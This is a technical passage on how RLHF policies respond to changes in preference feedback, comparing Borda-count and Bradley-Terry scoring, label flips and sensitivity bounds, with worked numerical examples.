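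At very low temperatures, a simpler bound is tighter. In KL = E′[d]/T − log M, the first term is at most the largest change divided by T, and log M is at least the smallest change divided by T, so the KL divergence is at most w/T. For w = 0.1 and T = 0.01, this bound is 10 instead of 12.5.

Score errors can also lower a policy's value on the regularized objective. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) uses the fact that this shortfall exactly equals the temperature T times the policy's KL divergence from the ideal policy. Combined with the bound on the KL divergence, this limits the shortfall to w²/(8T), so halving the width w of the score errors cuts the limit to a quarter. For w = 0.1, the limit is 0.00125 at a temperature of 1 and 0.0125 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, w²/(8T) grows without limit, but the simpler bound still limits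 the shortfall to w.

This difference affects how quickly a system can learn. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a learner that receives noisy rewards instead of comparisons. In standard models with a fixed temperature, its total shortfall over n rounds grows roughly as log n. For learners that try to find the single best action, the usual upper bound on the shortfall grows roughly as √n.

If someone using the trained policy always takes the most probable response instead of sampling one, they in effect set the temperature to zero, and a tiny score change can again switch the response. The bound covers only the probabilities that training produces, so it does not rule out this switch.

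### Why adding a constant changes nothing

If every score rises by 5, all the changes are equal, so w is zero and the bound requires the policies to be identical. The probabilities stay the same because, at a temperature of 1, each exp(score) and their sum both become about 148 times larger. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) accounts for this in a related bound by letting us subtract any constant from the difference between two sets of scores before measuring its size.

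For language models, the constant can differ between prompts, because the policy only divides probability among responses to the same prompt. If a reward model's scores for all answers to cooking questions rise by the same amount, the policy still answers those questions the same way.

When trajectories vary in length, adding a positive constant to the reward for every step shifts the policy towards longer trajectories. For example, an extra 0.1 per step raises the total reward of a 10-step trajectory by 1 and that of a 40-step trajectory by 4, so w is 3.

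### What the bound leaves out

The bound takes the score changes as given. The same change in the labels produces score changes of different sizes under different scoring methods, such as Borda counts and Bradley-Terry scores.

It also compares the exact optimum for the old scores with the exact optimum for the new ones, and training reaches neither. Suppose each run ends within a total variation of e from its optimum. The two trained policies can then differ by as much as

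w/(4T) + 2e

With w = 0.1, T = 1 and e = 0.1, the total is 0.225, of which the scores account for only 0.025.

Optimization errors can be much larger than that. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a task in which the reward drops abruptly at a threshold. Some settings of the optimizer Adam gave sustained learning, while with others the policy's reward fluctuated widely or stayed near the bottom. In one run near collapse, the network that estimated future rewards ranked actions on either side of the threshold in the wrong order. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), language-model training can be unstable because giving one score to a whole response pushes many of its tokens (the word fragments the model produces) in the same direction, whether or not each token helped. The resulting updates are noisy.

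Another problem is that limited data can lead experimenters to underestimate the width w, which covers every trajectory the policy could produce, including those that nobody has compared or seen. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the old policy, and its score rises by 10 while all the others stay the same. Its new probability is about 2% at a temperature of 1, or 99.8% at a temperature of 0.5 with the same starting probability. An experimenter who checked the scores of a few thousand typical responses would probably have missed this response and reported a w close to zero.

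Optimization makes such surprises more likely because it moves the policy towards outputs that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that a trained policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. A reward model can predict the original comparisons well and still be badly wrong about those outputs.

In practice, one reward network usually scores every trajectory, so the scores also depend on shared parameters. The running example instead gives A, B and C separate scores, like entries in a table. A trajectory's score can be the sum of the network's rewards for its steps, as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments and the standard method that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) describes. In that case, trajectories with a step in common share that step's reward.

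Suppose trajectories A and C both include the same braking manoeuvre and B includes a swerve instead. A judge prefers A to B, but the label is recorded the wrong way round. Training on that label might lower the reward for braking by 0.2 and raise the reward for swerving by 0.2. A's score then falls by 0.2 and B's rises by 0.2. C's score also falls by 0.2, although C was not in the comparison. So does the score of every other trajectory with one such braking manoeuvre, including trajectories that no judge has seen.

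The bound still holds with w = 0.4 if those are the largest changes in either direction. But to find w, the experimenter has to retrain the reward network and compare its scores across the trajectories the policy might produce, not only those in the mislabeled comparison.

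## Policies built on Borda counts

A Borda count is an average of win probabilities, so we can calculate exactly how much it changes when the feedback changes. Substituting that change into w²/(8T²) bounds the change in the policy. Some training methods aim for exactly the policy that results from using Borda counts as scores. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) derives this policy for identity policy optimisation, which replaces the score in RLHF's objective with the average win probability against a fixed set of opponents. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a wider family of objectives that apply an increasing function to each win probability before averaging. Leaving the probabilities unchanged gives the Borda count, while converting them to log-odds gives RLHF with Bradley-Terry scores if the Bradley-Terry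 model fits.

### One altered win probability

Suppose each trajectory has m opponents with equal weight, and A's win probability over B falls by δ. A's count falls by δ/m, B's rises by δ/m, and no other count changes. The score changes therefore span w = 2δ/m, and

KL ≤ δ² / (2m²T²)

total variation ≤ δ / (2mT)

If A and B each have 99 equally weighted opponents, changing A's probability of beating B from 1 to 0 changes each of their Borda counts by only about 0.01. If the weights are unequal, the change in A's count depends on B's weight in A's average. For example, if half of A's comparisons are against B and A's probability of beating B falls by δ, A's count falls by δ/2, however many other opponents there are.

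Adding opponents protects the policy less than these formulas suggest, because the temperature usually has to fall as the number of trajectories grows. If the judges agree perfectly on how to rank 100 trajectories, the counts are 1/99 apart, and a policy that produces the best trajectory 89% of the time needs a temperature of about 0.0046. If the best trajectory's win probability over the second-best then falls by 0.1, w/T is 0.44. The same fall gives a w/T of 0.49 in the running example, which has only three trajectories, so the two policies are about equally sensitive to it.

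### The running example

In the running example, A's win probability over B falls from 90% to 80%. The new counts are

A: (0.800 + 0.988)/2 = 0.894

B: (0.200 + 0.900)/2 = 0.550

C: (0.100 + 0.012)/2 = 0.056

At a temperature of 0.202, the Borda policy gave A a probability of 89% before the change. To get the new policy, we subtract C's count from each count, divide by the temperature and take the exponential. With unrounded inputs, this gives 63.24 for A, 11.53 for B and 1 for C, which add up to 75.77. A's new probability is 63.24/75.77, or 83.5%.

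| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count before | 0.944 | 0.500 | 0.056 |
| Borda count after | 0.894 | 0.550 | 0.056 |
| Policy before | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Policy after | 83.5% | 15.2% | 1.3% |

The total variation is 0.055 and the KL divergence is 0.014, both a little under half of what the bound allows. The policy's odds of A over B fall from 9:1 to about 5.5:1, while the judges' odds fall further, to 4:1. C's probability rises slightly even though its count stays the same, because A's weight shrinks by more than B's grows and the probabilities must add up to 1.

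Some papers, including Lin and Brown's, also count a trajectory as one of its own opponents, with a win probability of one half. With three trajectories, this shrinks every difference between counts by a third. The temperature that gives A a probability of 89% is then 0.135 instead of 0.202, and that probability again falls to 83.5%. Comparing temperatures across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

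A's loss depends on the temperature and is largest, at 5.8 percentage points, when the temperature is about 0.25. At a temperature of 1, A falls only from 48.7% to 46.7%, because the policy barely responds to the counts. The loss is also small at 0.1, where A falls from 98.8% to 96.9%, and at 0.05, where it falls from 99.99% to 99.90%, because A is so far ahead.

### Flips on every pair

Independent flips at rate e change a Borda count by the same formula as a single win probability:

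new Borda(A) = (1 − 2e) × Borda(A) + e

The added e is the same for every trajectory, so it doesn't affect the policy. The only other change is that every difference between counts is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With unlimited data and a flip rate below one half, the trajectories therefore stay in the same order, and the policy is the one that clean feedback would give at a temperature of T/(1 − 2e).

A flip rate of 10% raises the effective temperature in the running example from 0.202 to 0.253. A's probability falls to 83.2%, almost the same as when only the pair A and B changed, but C gains more of the lost probability and rises to 2.5%. At a flip rate of 50%, all the counts are 0.5, so training doesn't change the starting policy. Above 50%, the order of the counts reverses.

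Lowering the temperature or using a fixed KL budget corrects for independent label flips, as it does for a noisier annotator. If each label is flipped with probability e, the temperature has to be multiplied by 1 − 2e. The same correction works for position bias when the order is random, because the bias then also takes the form of independent flips.

None of this holds if judges mislabel some pairs more often than others. Suppose X beats Z 90% of the time, Y beats Z 80% of the time, and X and Y are evenly matched. X's Borda count is 0.70 and Y's is 0.65. If judges mix up X and Z on 20% of labels, perhaps because the two look alike, X's win probability over Z drops to 74% and its count to 0.62. Y now ranks above X, and collecting more labels will only reinforce this wrong order.

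### Counts from a limited number of comparisons

Real counts come from a finite number of comparisons. If a trajectory meets n randomly drawn opponents, the standard error of its count is

√(Borda × (1 − Borda) / n)

which is never more than 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 0.5 for 10,000. The temperature divides the error along with everything else in the count, so a policy with a tenth of the temperature needs 100 times as many comparisons to be equally reliable.

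With 100 labels on each pair in the running example, the difference between A's and B's counts has a standard error of 0.034, which makes A's probability uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points. The perturbation lowered that probability by 5.5 points, so an experimenter could probably distinguish its effect from sampling noise, though not with 25 labels per pair, which would double the uncertainty.

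Flips make the sampling problem worse, even though they don't change the order in the long run. They shrink the gap between two counts without shrinking the sampling error, so detecting the gap takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons, where e is the flip rate. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

The choice of opponents also adds noise to Borda counts. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* simulates 100 items with known values and about 550 random comparisons, an average of 11 opponents per item. Borda counts tracked the true values less well than Bradley-Terry scores did, probably because a Borda count ignores how strong an item's opponents were. When every item met every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons, the correlation between Borda counts and true values rose to about 0.96.

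Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, avoid bias from the choice of opponents by drawing both trajectories in each comparison uniformly at random. Their estimate is right on average for any preferences, including cyclic ones. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time, every count is 0.5 and the Borda policy keeps the starting probabilities. However, uniform sampling uses many comparisons on trajectories already known to be poor.

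Borda rules are also less reliable when some trajectories are rarely sampled. *Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds how much average satisfaction a Borda rule loses through limited data. When each person supplies one comparison, the main error term is inversely proportional to both the square root of the number of comparisons and the sampling share of the rarest option. If that share halves, keeping the error term the same takes about four times as many comparisons.

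### Ranking by number of wins

How many comparisons are enough to get the ranking right? Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, answer this for the simplest possible method, which is to count each item's wins and pick the k items with the most. Let N be the number of items, c the expected number of comparisons per item, and Δ the gap in average win probability between the k-th item and the next one. Counting wins finds the right k items with a probability of at least 1 − 1/N² if

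Δ ≥ 4√(log N / c)

For 100 items and a gap of 0.1, c has to be about 7,400, or 74 comparisons per pair. Shah and Wainwright also prove that if the gap is below one seventh of √(log N / c), then for some set of win probabilities every method gets the top k wrong at least one time in seven. In the same example, that happens below about nine comparisons per item. The two results have the same form, so no method can beat counting by more than a constant factor, but in this example neither result covers values of c between about 9 and 7,400.

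The theorem assumes nothing about where the win probabilities come from. It allows for careless judges, conflicting goals and circular preferences, as long as the gap in average win probability remains and the comparisons are independent. But the "right" items are those with the highest average win probability under the noisy feedback, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are the best by any other standard.

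Shah and Wainwright then compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley-Terry data. They simulated 500 items and looked for the top 125. Both methods were always right when the data came from a Bradley-Terry model. Spectral MLE often failed when the data did not fit the model, for instance when two groups of people had opposite preferences, or when one item always beat the top quarter and lost to everything else. Counting stayed accurate in both cases.

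The failures in the simulation must come from the way Spectral MLE approximates the Bradley-Terry fit, rather than from Bradley-Terry scores themselves. The simulation compared every pair equally often, and in that case an exact fit ranks items by their number of wins, as counting does. The paper's tests on crowd workers are better evidence, because the right answers didn't depend on how a score is defined. Workers judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart, which piano note was higher and which text had more spelling mistakes, and got 17%, 20% and 40% of comparisons wrong, respectively. Counting again beat Spectral MLE on all three tasks, though each had only 8 to 16 items.

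*Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (2014) reports a similar result for simulated students who rank small bundles of each other's work. Borda did better than two alternative methods at every non-zero noise level tested, up to 50%.

### How often the winner changes

These results concern whether a ranking is correct, which doesn't determine whether it is stable. For a policy at a very low temperature, stability depends on how often the top trajectory changes. Research on voting has measured this directly.

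In *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting*, Heilman (2022) simulated elections in which voters ranked the candidates at random. He then replaced a small share of the votes with new random rankings and checked whether the winner changed.

| Voting rule, three candidates | 1% of votes replaced | 10% of votes replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first places) | 6.6% | 20.9% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% |
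| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% |
| Copeland (most head-to-head majorities) | 11.7% | 24.3% |

Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable rule for large elections of this kind among fair rules that never elect a candidate who loses to every rival head to head. Plurality can elect such a candidate, so it isn't an exception. He proves the conjecture for three candidates when heavy noise leaves the new votes almost unrelated to the old ones. The general case would follow from a separate conjecture about plurality.

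*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) finds a different order. Of the five rules it tested, Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners and plurality had the least robust. The difference probably arises because the votes in these elections scattered around one shared ranking, so the best candidate usually won its head-to-head contests comfortably, whereas Heilman's random voters produced many near-ties. Borda did well with both kinds of voter, which supports it more strongly than either study alone.

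Even so, replacing 1% of the votes changed the Borda winner in one in fifteen elections. At zero temperature, each change of winner would have replaced the whole policy. Averaging makes the counts more stable, but it can't prevent these abrupt policy changes.

### Labels from people with other goals

Random errors at least cancel out in the long run. People with different goals disagree consistently, and Lin and Brown prove two theorems about how much damage they can do. Their system sorts annotators by goal and learns a separate set of scores for each one, but it sometimes sorts people wrongly. Suppose a share e of the labels that should reflect one goal actually come from people with others. The count is then a mixture:

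new Borda = (1 − e) × Borda for the intended goal + e × Borda for the other people

The first theorem concerns the order. Write |T| for the number of trajectories (the T here is the set of trajectories, not the temperature), and suppose trajectory i ranks above trajectory j for the intended goal. If annotators with that goal always choose the trajectory they prefer, and no two trajectories tie, each step in rank is worth 1/|T| in the count. The intended annotators therefore put i ahead by

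(1 − e) × rank gap / |T|

The other people can reduce this lead by at most e, since a Borda count always lies between 0 and 1. So i stays ahead whenever

rank gap > |T| × e / (1 − e)

With 100 trajectories and e = 0.1, the right-hand side is 11.1, so any pair at least 12 ranks apart keeps its order. This guarantee is close to the best possible, because if the other tenth of the labels all come from people who rank j first and i last, a gap of 11 ranks becomes an exact tie and a gap of 10 is reversed.

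This guarantee is modest for a policy that concentrates on its top-ranked trajectory. It ensures only that the trajectory ranked first after the feedback changes was in the top 12 before. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly quality drops below first place, which ranks don't show.

The second theorem concerns the policy. Each count moves by at most e in either direction, so w is at most 2e, and the same Hoeffding argument as before gives

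KL ≤ e² / (2 × temperature²)

| Share of labels from people with other goals | Safe rank gap, 100 trajectories | KL limit, temperature 1 | KL limit, temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 12 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 43 | 0.045 | 4.5 |

The limit is 0.005 at a temperature of 1, but a Borda policy at that temperature only weakly favors better trajectories. If the 100 trajectories start with equal probabilities, the best one gets 1.6% and the worst 0.6%. At a temperature of 0.1, the best one still gets under 10%, and the limit rises to 0.5, which allows half of the probability to move. Giving the best trajectory 89% would take a temperature below 0.005, where the theorem gives no useful limit.

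More fundamentally, the second theorem doesn't bound policies built on Bradley-Terry scores, which are what Lin and Brown's system learns. It uses Borda counts instead because Bradley-Terry scores have no simple formula. Lin and Brown justify the swap by the shared ranking, which makes the two policies identical as the temperature approaches zero, but the bound also grows without limit there. At any other temperature, the policies also depend on the gaps between scores, and Bradley-Terry gaps can be far larger than 1. The first theorem is only about order, so it does carry over to Bradley-Terry scores, given unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons on every pair.

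### The price of stability

Borda counts are stable largely because they lie between 0 and 1, but this also means they can't represent one trajectory as vastly worse than another. If the starting policy gives every trajectory the same probability, the learned policy can make the best at most exp(1/T) times as likely as the worst, where T is the temperature. At T = 0.202, that limit is 141. A trajectory that every judge rejects against every opponent, say because it is dangerous, still gets at least 1/141 of the best one's probability. Lowering the temperature reduces this minimum but makes the policy more sensitive wherever counts are close.

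Differences near the ends of the scale shrink the most. If A's win probability over C rises from 98.8% to 99.9%, the odds go from 81:1 to 999:1, but A's count rises by only about 0.006. A rise from 50% to 51.1% would increase the count by the same amount.

Zhang and Ranganath analyse an even steadier method, which trains a model simply to imitate the winning responses. Ideally, this produces a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by its Borda count, with no exponential and no temperature. In the running example, the perturbation lowers A's probability only from 53% to 51%. But the policy still produces something other than A almost half the time, even though A beats every rival at least 80% of the time.

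Borda counts also don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families, but a minority badly need the information. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it is better by 9.2 points on average. The response that leaves it out still wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher count, and the counts would be the same if the minority gained 5 points or 500.

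Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this happens generally. When people always choose what they prefer, the Borda count replaces each person's benefit from a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. They regard this as only partly a fault, since a method that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a few extremists decide what the model does.

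A response can even win every head-to-head vote and lose on Borda count. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 49% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats both rivals by 51% to 49%, but its Borda count is only 0.51, while Y's is 0.745 because nobody ranks Y last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like methods in RLHF. The example also shows how Borda counts are stable. If 2% of people switch from the first ranking to the second, X goes from winning both of its contests to losing both, but no Borda count changes by more than 0.02.

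*Distortion of AI Alignment* compares the average benefit from the Borda winner with that from the best possible choice. If people always pick what they prefer, there is no limit to how much worse the Borda winner can be. The paper assumes instead that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, so people with strong preferences choose more consistently than people who are nearly indifferent. This noise carries some information about how much people care. If someone who gets the maximum benefit from one response and none from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time, the Borda winner provides at least 16% of the best possible average benefit. With one comparison per person and many options, no method can guarantee more than about 39%, so much of the shortfall comes from relying on comparisons at all.

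## Policies built on Bradley-Terry scores

Unlike Borda counts, Bradley-Terry scores can represent one trajectory as much worse than another. If judges prefer A to B 99.9% of the time, their scores differ by 6.9, and at a temperature of 1 the policy produces A 999 times as often as B. But a small change in a win probability near 0 or 1 can change the scores a great deal. The resulting change in the policy depends partly on which pairs the judges compared.

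### What the fit matches

The fit chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable. Take one comparison between A and X. If A's score rises slightly, the log-probability of the observed label changes at the rate

1 − P(A ≻ X) if A won

−P(A ≻ X) if A lost

At the best fit, these rates add up to zero over all of A's comparisons. Therefore

number of comparisons A won = sum of P(A ≻ X) over A's comparisons

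and the same holds for every other trajectory. The model's predicted wins equal the observed wins. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, call this the retrodictive criterion. They also show that win totals are all the fit needs from the labels, once we know how often each pair met. Suppose A wins one more label against B, B wins one more against C, and C wins one more against A, with the number of comparisons fixed. No total changes, so no score changes.

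If every pair of trajectories is compared equally often, a trajectory's Borda count is its win total divided by its number of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit then uses the same information as a Borda policy and differs only in how it converts that information into scores.

### The same order with different spacing

With equal numbers of comparisons and a free score for each trajectory, the two methods also rank trajectories identically. To see why, count each trajectory as one of its own opponents, which doesn't change the order of the counts. The fit's condition becomes

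Borda(A) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(X)))) over all trajectories X

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every trajectory, so a trajectory with a higher count always has a higher score. Halpern and colleagues give this form of the proof. It requires only that the best-fitting scores be finite, so it holds even if the Bradley-Terry model is false.

The equivalence can fail when trajectories are compared against different opponents. Suppose D wins 40% of its comparisons, all against a strong opponent, and E wins 60%, all against a weak one. E has the higher Borda count. But if the strong opponent beats the weak one 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that D would beat E 80% of the time. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the two rankings can disagree in this way even when the model holds exactly.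 The equivalence can also fail when trajectories can't be scored independently of one another. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), no method that scores trajectories by a weighted sum of their features can reproduce the Borda rule in general.

Even when Bradley-Terry and Borda scores give the same order, the policies built on them can differ. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly. The Bradley-Terry gap between B and C is then 11 times the gap between A and B, while the Borda gap is only 7 times as large. At a temperature of 1, the Bradley-Terry policy gives C a probability of 0.4%. A Borda policy with the same odds of A over B gives C a probability of 2.5%.

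### How quickly the score gap changes

When the model fits exactly, the gap between two scores is the log-odds of the win probability p, which is log p − log(1 − p). Its slope is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p))

The slope is 4 at 50%, 11 at 90% and 101 at 99%. The table shows what happens with only two trajectories when a win probability falls by one percentage point.

| Win probability | Bradley-Terry gap | Reduction | Borda gap | Reduction |
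|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 54% | 0.20 to 0.16 | 20% | 0.10 to 0.08 | 20% |
| 90% to 89% | 2.20 to 2.09 | 5% | 0.80 to 0.78 | 2.5% |
| 99% to 98% | 4.60 to 3.89 | 15% | 0.98 to 0.96 | 2% |
| 99.9% to 98.9% | 6.91 to 4.50 | 35% | 1.00 to 0.98 | 2% |

When the preferred trajectory wins close to 50% of comparisons, a drop in its win rate shrinks the Bradley-Terry and Borda gaps by almost the same proportion, so equally sharp policies react almost equally. When the win rate drops from 99% to 98%, the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks by 0.70, or 15%, while the Borda gap shrinks by only 2%.

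Even so, if the temperature is 1 and both trajectories start with equal probabilities, the Bradley-Terry policy in this example produces A 99% of the time before the change and 98% afterwards. Under these conditions, the formula that turns scores into a policy is the same as the one that turns scores into win probabilities. The slope of the log-odds is large, but the small slope of the policy, p(1 − p), cancels it exactly. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use the term preference matching for a policy that keeps the judges' preference ratios in this way.

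A Borda policy that also starts at 99% falls only to 98.9%, so the Bradley-Terry policy is still about ten times as sensitive here.

At temperatures other than 1, a change in A's win probability generally changes the policy's probability of A by a different amount. At a temperature of 2, a fall in A's win probability from 99% to 98% lowers the policy's probability of A from 90.9% to 87.5%. At a temperature of 0.1, the same fall has almost no effect, but a fall from 52% to 51% lowers the policy's probability of A from 69% to 60%.

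### Pairs that the judges never compared

The cancellation depends on judges comparing the pair directly. Often they haven't, and the model has to infer the win probability from comparisons with a third trajectory. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, by Ziwei Xu and Mohan Kankanhalli, analyses this case. (The author of *The Policy Cliff* is a different Xu.)

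Their measure is M-sensitivity. A predicted probability is M-sensitive to another probability if its slope with respect to that probability is greater than M in absolute value. If M is 10, for example, a tiny change in the other probability changes the predicted one by more than ten times as much.

Take three trajectories J, K and L. Judges have compared J with K and K with L, but not J with L. As in the running example, the odds multiply along the chain:

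odds(J over L) = odds(J over K) × odds(K over L)

Changing P(J ≻ K) first changes the score gap, at a rate of 1/(p(1 − p)). The change in the gap then changes P(J ≻ L). Putting the two steps together gives

slope = P(J ≻ L)(1 − P(J ≻ L)) / [P(J ≻ K)(1 − P(J ≻ K))]

For a directly compared pair, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the slope is 1. Here the slope can be much larger, because the denominator can be close to zero while the numerator is near its maximum of one quarter. This happens when judges strongly prefer both J and L to K and the two large score gaps nearly cancel.

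Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the slope has no upper bound. For any M, P(J ≻ L) is M-sensitive to P(J ≻ K) at some win probabilities where P(J ≻ K) is close enough to 1. The theorem covers any model in which win probabilities depend smoothly and symmetrically on score differences. For Bradley-Terry, they find the exact region where M-sensitivity occurs. In one part of it, P(K ≻ L) is below 1/(M + 1), which is 4.8% for M = 20, and P(J ≻ K) is above a threshold that depends on P(K ≻ L). The other part is the mirror image, with P(K ≻ L) above M/(M + 1) and P(J ≻ K) below a corresponding threshold.

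In one example, P(J ≻ K) is 99% and P(K ≻ L) is 2% in the data. Two models learn slightly different values for P(J ≻ K).

| | J over K | K over L | Inferred J over L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% |
| Second model | 98.01% | 2% | 50.1% |

For the first model, multiplying odds of 9,999 to 1 by odds of 1 to 49 gives about 204 to 1. The published text gives the inferred probability as 0.96, but its formula and the authors' slides both give 0.995. A difference of two percentage points on one pair therefore leads to a difference of 49 points on another.

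The policy changes just as much. With equal starting probabilities and a temperature of 1, the first model's scores give J a probability of 99.5%, while the second model's give J 49.6% and L 49.4%. The policy is a smooth function of the scores, but the scores have changed by more than 5.

Borda counts can have the same problem. If J and L are each compared only with K, their Borda counts start at 0.9999 and 0.98. A Borda policy needs a temperature of about 0.004 to favour J as strongly as the first model does. At that temperature, the same change lowers J's probability from 99.5% to 51%.

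Comparing J and L directly helps far more. Suppose judges also compare J with L, as often as the other two pairs, and prefer J 66.9% of the time. The same change in P(J ≻ K) then lowers the fitted P(J ≻ L) only from 67.5% to 66.3%. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) gives a general approximation for the effect of changing one label. It weights each existing comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the fitted probability that one option is preferred to the other. Labels on close pairs therefore stabilize the scores much more than labels on near-unanimous ones.

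Xu and Kankanhalli's area formula implies that if the two known win probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, the slope would exceed 2 in 7.4% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Reward models produce extreme probabilities more often than uniform draws would. On 8,552 pairs of chatbot responses, one 70-billion-parameter reward model gave the human-preferred response a win probability of at least 99% in 21% of cases and below 5% in 14%. A smaller reward model reached 99% in 2% of cases.

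Another constructed example uses the larger model. A user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. The reply "Why do you want to know this?" beats a long harmful answer 99.9% of the time, and a slightly longer refusal beats it 98.2% of the time. Against a shorter, less harmful answer, the first refusal wins 95% of the time and the second only 44%. The two refusals' scores differ by 3.3, but this gap is hard to see when both percentages are close to 100%. Ranking a refusal below a harmful answer is worrying, but the example involves no change to the feedback and no retraining.

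Xu and Kankanhalli trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on synthetic preferences about a dog, a cat and a bird, using direct preference optimization, which trains the policy without a separate reward model. The first animal beat the second in 99% of labels. They varied the share of labels in which the second beat the third from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and included no labels comparing the first with the third. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first animal's probability of beating the third should rise from 0% to 84% when that share rises from 0% to 5%. In the trained models, this probability did swing from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data. When the first two animals were evenly matched instead, it changed roughly in proportion to the share. Some of the large swings occurred outside the regions predicted by the Bradley-Terry model, so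 the formula explains only part of the language models' behavior.

The paper argues that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken strong preferences. It also suggests collecting rankings of three or more options, because the probability of a complete ranking has smaller sensitive regions than the probability of a pairwise preference. This comparison gives the suggestion limited support, because a complete ranking is a different and usually less probable event, and a small change in its probability doesn't guarantee a small change in the scores or the policy.

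### Flipped labels shrink strong preferences most

Independent flips multiply every Borda gap by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate. They shrink Bradley-Terry gaps unevenly. With a flip rate of 10%, two trajectories compared only with each other have these gaps:

| Win probability, clean | With flips | Score gap, clean | With flips | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 20% |
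| 90% | 82% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 31% |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |
| 99.9% | 89.9% | 6.91 | 2.19 | 68% |

Flipped labels limit how large the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores can be. Even if every judge prefers A, a 10% flip rate makes A lose one label in ten, so the gap can't exceed log 9, or 2.20. At that flip rate, preferences of 99% and 99.9% produce almost the same gap. A 1% flip rate reduces the gap by 35% for a 99.9% preference, but by only 2% for a 60% preference.

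A single lower temperature generally can't undo the effect of flipped labels, because strong preferences need a larger correction than weak ones. If the flip rate is known, the experimenter can build it into the model, as Christiano and colleagues did when they assumed that humans sometimes answer at random. But assuming too high a flip rate makes the estimated score gaps too large. If the model assumes that 5% of labels are flipped but A wins 98% of comparisons, no finite score gap can match that win rate.

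In the running example, flipping 10% of the labels on every pair lowers A's probability from 89.0% to 73.7% and raises C's from 1.1% to 5.7% under Bradley-Terry at a temperature of 1. The same flips lower A's probability to 83.2% under the Borda policy that started from the same probabilities. Because the example is symmetrical, lowering the Bradley-Terry temperature to 0.58 restores the original policy exactly.

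### Unanimous labels

If A wins all of its comparisons, raising its score always makes the labels more probable, so there is no best finite score, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains. More generally, a unique finite fit exists only if each group has at least one win over the other however we divide the trajectories into two groups. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the same condition in terms of a network with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to get from any trajectory to any other by following the arrows.

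Regularization keeps the scores finite by penalising extreme values. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) describes a version that is equivalent to giving each trajectory two imaginary comparisons, one won and one lost. If the imaginary opponent has a score of zero and A beats B every time, the fitted gap between their scores is 2.8 after 10 labels, 4.8 after 100 and 7.0 after 1,000. The gap therefore depends heavily on the number of labels, even though the labels are unanimous in each case.

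Flipping one of the 100 labels then reduces the gap from 4.8 to 4.0 and, at a temperature of 1, the policy's probability of A from 99.2% to 98.2%. Without the penalty, the gap would have fallen from infinity to 4.6. The penalty makes the change in scores finite, but the policy's probability of A falls by about one percentage point with or without it. Stopping a neural network's training early also keeps its scores finite, but the gaps then depend on when training stops.

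Unanimous data are common because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, each pair usually has at most one labeler. Data also become unanimous when developers replace several labels for a pair with the majority choice before fitting, which Halpern and colleagues say is done in many prominent systems. If developers do this for every pair, trajectories are ranked by how many head-to-head majorities they win, as under the Copeland rule. The ranking then no longer responds to changes in strong preferences, such as a drop in win probability from 90% to 80%. It becomes much more sensitive to changes in close ones, since a drop from 51% to 49% reverses the pair's majority.

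### When no scores fit the preferences

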